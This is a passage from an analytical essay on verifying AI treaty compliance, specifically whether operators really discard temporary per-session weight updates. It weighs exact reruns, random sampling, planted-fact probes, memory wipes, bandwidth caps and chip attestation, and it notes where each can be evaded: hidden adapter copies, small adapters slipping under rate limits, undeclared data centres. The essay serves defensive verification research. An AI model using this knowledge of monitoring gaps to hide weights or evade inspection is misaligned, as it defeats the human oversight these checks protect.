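Gradient steps amplify rounding differences, because each step starts from weights that already contain the last step's errors. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two training runs used the same base model, seed and settings, and their losses matched for the first two steps and diverged from the third step on. Temporary updates often take ten steps or more, so an inspector who compared only the final weights might see a mismatch even if the operator had been honest.

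Checking shorter stretches of training reduces the drift. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a verifier can reproduce a few training steps, up to rounding, from a committed starting state and a committed sequence of data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training into blocks and applies two tests to each. Fingerprints show whether anyone has altered the recorded data, and a numerical comparison with a set tolerance shows whether the computation was right. Each block depends only on the states at its boundaries, so verifiers can check many blocks in parallel.

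But the inspector then needs the weights at each boundary, which are the files that a persistence rule requires the operator to delete. Keeping them would also be impractical, since saving a 340-megabyte adapter after each of ten steps would take 340 petabytes a day for the 100-million-query service. A 32-byte fingerprint of each state would take only 32 gigabytes a day, but fingerprints are useful only if the rerun reproduces every bit, since the smallest rounding difference changes them completely. The compressed records of Karvonen and colleagues might offer a compromise because they preserve approximate distances between sets of numbers, but they were tested on a model's activity, not on updated weights.

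In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, argues that exact reruns are possible with almost no loss of performance. Cankaya found that unmodified inference software gave results identical to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size (the number of requests processed together) and division of work among chips stayed the same. Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one extra whole number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip. Some compressed models remained unpredictable because their software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, but a treaty could exclude that software.

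Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks that tolerate some mismatch to remain necessary, because providers use different chips and software. That expectation applies to independent companies, which have no reason to make their systems uniform. A treaty could require anyone who wants an exemption to declare their chips and log their batch sizes.

Cankaya's experiments cover inference but not gradient steps. Evidence on training is thinner, but it points the same way. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications behind both training and inference exactly on ordinary processors, provided the verifier knows which type of chip ran them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) comes with a tool for auditing any step of a small model's pre-training on several kinds of consumer hardware. Its developers distinguish a computation that repeats exactly on one machine from one that gives the same bits on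 different machines, and inspectors would need the latter unless they used the operator's type of chip or emulated it. Nobody seems to have shown exact reruns of temporary updates on a frontier-sized model. The sample clause could make them more feasible with an extra condition, which again comes from no existing draft:

For each exempt session, the operator records the input, all random seeds, the chip type, the software version and the batch sizes. The operator gives the inspectors a fingerprint of this record before they choose which sessions to rerun.

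### How many requests to check

Suppose 0.1 per cent of requests start from weights that still carry state from an earlier session. One random check misses the problem with probability 0.999, and 3,000 checks all miss it with probability

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspectors therefore have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such request. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is 3 divided by the share of bad requests, however many customers the service has. The table uses the 10,000-token document and 70-billion-weight model from earlier. Rerunning the update and the reading once for that case takes about 18 seconds on an H100.

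| Share of requests carrying earlier state | Reruns for a 95 per cent chance of finding one | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 300 | 1.5 hours |
| 0.1 per cent | 3,000 | 15 hours |
| 0.01 per cent | 30,000 | 6 days |
| One in a million | 3 million | 21 months |

Even the last row would require only about 630 chips for a day, compared with the 20,000 that make the updates. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves, and the operator must not be able to predict it. Rinberg and colleagues make this one of their basic assumptions.

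The calculation also assumes that each rerun gives a clear result. If inspectors recognised only half of the bad requests they checked, they would need 6,000 checks. False alarms are the bigger problem. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) reran honest answers from four open models and found harmless mismatches in 0.40 to 1.75 per cent of tokens. Between 41 and 87 per cent of the answers contained at least one mismatch. An inspector who treated every mismatch as a violation would accuse an honest operator between about 1,240 and 2,620 times in 3,000 checks.

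A low error rate per token can still produce many false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as below 1 per cent in the abstract and as 0.01 per cent in the introduction. If the rate applies to single tokens, 3,000 answers of 500 tokens would produce up to 15,000 false flags at the first rate and about 150 at the second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead build up evidence across many answers and limit the chance of any false alarm to 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. Their method raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated streams per model, each containing 250 honest answers. It needs separate calibration for each model and set of chips, and may need recalibrating when users start asking different kinds of questions. Exact reruns would avoid false alarms, since an honest answer would always match.

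### Planting a fact

Inspectors could run a simpler test that needs no access to logs or weights. They would give the model a document containing an invented fact, such as a six-digit code for an imaginary warehouse, then close the session and later ask for the code from another account. A model that had kept nothing would guess the code correctly about once in a million attempts, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that something had carried over. The inspectors would first have to rule out ordinary memory features, because a chatbot with frozen weights could also answer correctly from saved notes.

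A wrong answer would prove much less. In the SEAL experiments, training a model directly on 200 passages left it no better at answering questions about them, so the model might not recall a code even if the operator had kept the update. If the service reveals the probability the model assigns to each token, the inspectors could use a more sensitive test. They would rank each planted code's probability among those of 999 unplanted codes. If nothing carried over, the ranks would be random, and the average rank of 100 planted codes would be close to 500, with a standard error of about 29. An average of 400 would be very unlikely by chance.

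Inspectors can run the test only on a model they can talk to. They could use it to check whether a public service was quietly learning from its users, but not to check a developer's unreleased model.

### Copies that nobody has loaded

If the operator saves the lawyer's adapter to disk and then restores the base weights, the student's answer still comes from the base weights, as declared, and the rerun matches. No number of reruns would reveal the saved adapter, because the computation that the inspectors repeat never used it.

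If the operator writes the copy back into the declared service, later answers stop matching their reruns, so inspectors can enforce a rule on write-back fairly well by sampling. Any other use of the copy requires running it on chips whose work inspectors do not sample. Network taps can help in declared data centres, where inspectors could ask about unexplained traffic. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the April version of the network-tap proposal, places undeclared computing resources, which would include secret data centres, "fully outside" its scope.

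**Storage accounting.** An operator could declare all its disks, and inspectors could check that the declared contents fill the space in use. This would work against an operator that kept every adapter. The 100-million-query service would then add 34 petabytes a day, compared with about 5 terabytes for the documents they were trained on. But a thousand adapters would need only 340 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk, so the check could not rule out a small collection.

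**Memory wipes.** A wipe forces a server to overwrite everything it holds. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes tests by the company Amodo Design of a method with three parts:

1. *Fill.* The inspector sends a seed, and the server expands it into enough random-looking data to fill all its memory.
2. *Challenge.* The inspector asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and compares them with the expected values.
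3. *Timeout.* The server must answer within about a millisecond, too quickly to have recomputed the data.

The timeout works because the server computes each value from earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

H is a hash function, L(n) is the value at location n, p₁ to pₖ are earlier locations, and ‖ means joining numbers end to end. A server that had deleted a value would have to work back through the chain to rebuild it. In the Amodo design, rebuilding a value in main memory takes at least 65,536 hashes, and the test machine's processor could compute only about 40,900 in a millisecond. A fast, correct answer therefore shows that the value was in memory, and memory full of such values has no room for weights.

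Scaling up from bench tests, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Including 15 terabytes of disk could take over 24 hours, because the test drive slowed to a fraction of its advertised speed after writing about 12 gigabytes. A daily wipe would match the 24-hour limit in the sample clause. It would take up about 3 per cent of the server's time if it skipped the disks, but including them could leave no time for other work. Keeping disks out of the servers would help, but the operator would still need to store its business records somewhere, and inspectors would have to examine that storage separately.

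Wipes limit how long a copy can remain on the server. Inspectors also can't use them to confirm that the system reset the weights after each session, because a server handles many sessions between wipes. They would have to use reruns to check those sessions.

**Limits on outgoing data.** *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verification, proposes devices that limit the traffic of each rack (a cabinet of linked servers) to about 100 kilobytes per second. Text should fit within this limit, since the essay estimates from Google's reported traffic that a rack receives about 20 kilobytes of text per second and probably sends less. A 3-gigabyte model, the size the essay assumes, would take about eight hours to transfer at the limit.

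An adapter can be much smaller. One with 42 million numbers, a quarter of the size of the rank-32 adapter discussed earlier, is 84 megabytes and would need 14 minutes. The last column of the table assumes that inspectors also rerun a sample of outputs and can account for all but 1 per cent of the traffic, the figure the essay gives for current prototypes.

| File | Size | Transfer at 100 KB/s | Transfer at 1 KB/s |
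|---|---|---|---|
| All weights of a 70-billion-weight model | 140 GB | 16 days | 4.4 years |
| The essay's small model | 3 GB | 8 hours | 35 days |
| Rank-32 adapter | 340 MB | 57 minutes | 4 days |
| Smaller adapter | 84 MB | 14 minutes | 23 hours |

A limit designed to stop whole models is therefore too loose for adapters. To make the 84-megabyte file take eight hours, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about 3 kilobytes per second, which might leave too little bandwidth for a rack's ordinary answers. Wipes have the same problem. According to the essay, a wipe must cover all but about 0.005 per cent of a rack's memory to exclude a 1-gigabyte model. To exclude an 84-megabyte adapter, it would have to cover all but about 0.0004 per cent. Amodo aims to leave less than 1 gibibyte (about 1.1 gigabytes) unwiped, to hold the operating system and drivers.

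The essay rates bandwidth limits as achievable with a year's preparation, reruns as probably achievable and memory wipes as "maybe impractical". In a later note, its author expects prototypes of some of these measures within months and considers reruns and checks on memory use the most likely to work. All these ratings concern slowing large training runs, which is much easier than finding one adapter.

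### Attestation on the chip

On-chip attestation would be meant to show that no copy was ever made. In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the program. Anyone who trusts the chip can check that nobody altered the software. If inspectors had read the program and found no instruction that saves changed weights, the signature would be evidence that the operator had not saved any, at least from inside the protected area. Unlike a rerun, attestation would cover every session on that chip.

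*AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that modern processors and some AI chips can already prove that nobody has tampered with their code. It also reports that Anthropic has committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others can trace them to specific weights. For a model that trains on each request, the signature would have to cover the base weights and the update procedure, since the weights that produced the answer exist only for that request.

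The features are available, but they may not be secure enough for a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, describes on-chip methods as offering the greatest transparency of the six approaches it examines. It also lists unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust. China would have to believe that an American company had not built a way to forge the signatures, and chips that failed the test might need replacing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. They expected most of the methods in their 2024 report to need years of research, but they think developers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The processor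 could save snapshots of a chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work.

Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which need little new technology. These may be the best ways to find a hidden collection of adapters, since somebody has to build and use it. Their reliability is uncertain and depends on how many people know about the collection and how loyal those people are. The paper concerns work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, whereas one user's update takes a single chip 17 seconds.

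### Orders to delete a model

The United States has already made companies delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

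In both cases the company checked its own compliance and had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing. The FTC could ask for records and seek penalties if it found a breach. No public account seems to describe FTC staff searching a company's servers for remaining copies or testing its later products for traces of a deleted model.

Like the FDA's reliance on manufacturers' records, this arrangement needs a regulator with power over the company. Neither side would have that power over the other's laboratories. A laboratory's own government could punish a false statement, but that government might have ordered the violation. The FTC's orders also cover a few identifiable models, which the company deletes once. For a service that makes 100 million updates a day, a signed statement could describe the deletion procedure but not each deletion.

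### How certain inspectors need to be

These methods would be far too weak for a treaty that had to prevent every stray copy. But one saved adapter would not breach the MIRI draft's limits, and under the sample clause's ceiling, an operator would need at least 1,000 false resets to reach the Monitored Threshold, as calculated earlier.

Suppose that the combined effect of reruns, storage checks and whistleblowers is a 0.3 per cent chance of exposing each false reset. The chance of exposing at least one in 1,000 is then

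1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If each session were only as large as an update on a 10,000-token document, the operator would need about 600,000 sessions, and a 1 in 200,000 chance of detecting each false reset would be enough. These figures assume that the chances of detection are independent. If the operator kept everything at one well-hidden site, inspectors might find all of it or none of it, so the real probability of detection could be much lower.

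### Comparison with a ban on all weight changes

A treaty could avoid some of this work by banning all weight changes in deployed models. This would be stricter than the MIRI draft, which permits small training runs.

| What inspectors examine | All weight changes banned | Temporary changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a server's memory | Must match the declared fingerprint at all times | May legally differ during a session |
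| Gradient computation on a server | Evidence of a violation | Expected |
| Rerun of one 10,000-token request | Reading only, about 1.4 seconds on an H100 | Update and reading, about 18 seconds |
| Random choices to log | Those that pick tokens | Those that pick tokens and those in the update |
| A file of changed weights | Evidence of a violation | Legal until the session ends |

The extra computation for reruns is trivial. The larger problem is that changed weights become ambiguous evidence. If all updates were banned, one unannounced look at a server's memory could show whether the weights had changed. If only persistent updates were banned, inspectors would find changed weights on compliant servers too, and would have to rerun the session to know whether the changes were legitimate.

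Allowing temporary updates only in adapters would recover much of the simplicity. The base weights would have to match their fingerprint at all times, and inspectors would need to examine only a few hundred megabytes per session. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a similar saving for zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that it ran a computation correctly without showing the weights. The base model stays the same across requests and adapter training steps, so the operator can commit to it once and reuse the commitment. If updates overwrote the base weights, the operator would need a new commitment for every session. These proofs are still far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion weights, even without gradient steps.

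With or without a ban, the hardest part of the inspectors' job would be detecting secret training. An operator could copy users' documents to an undeclared data centre and train on them there, so inspectors would need to track chips, tap networks and protect whistleblowers.
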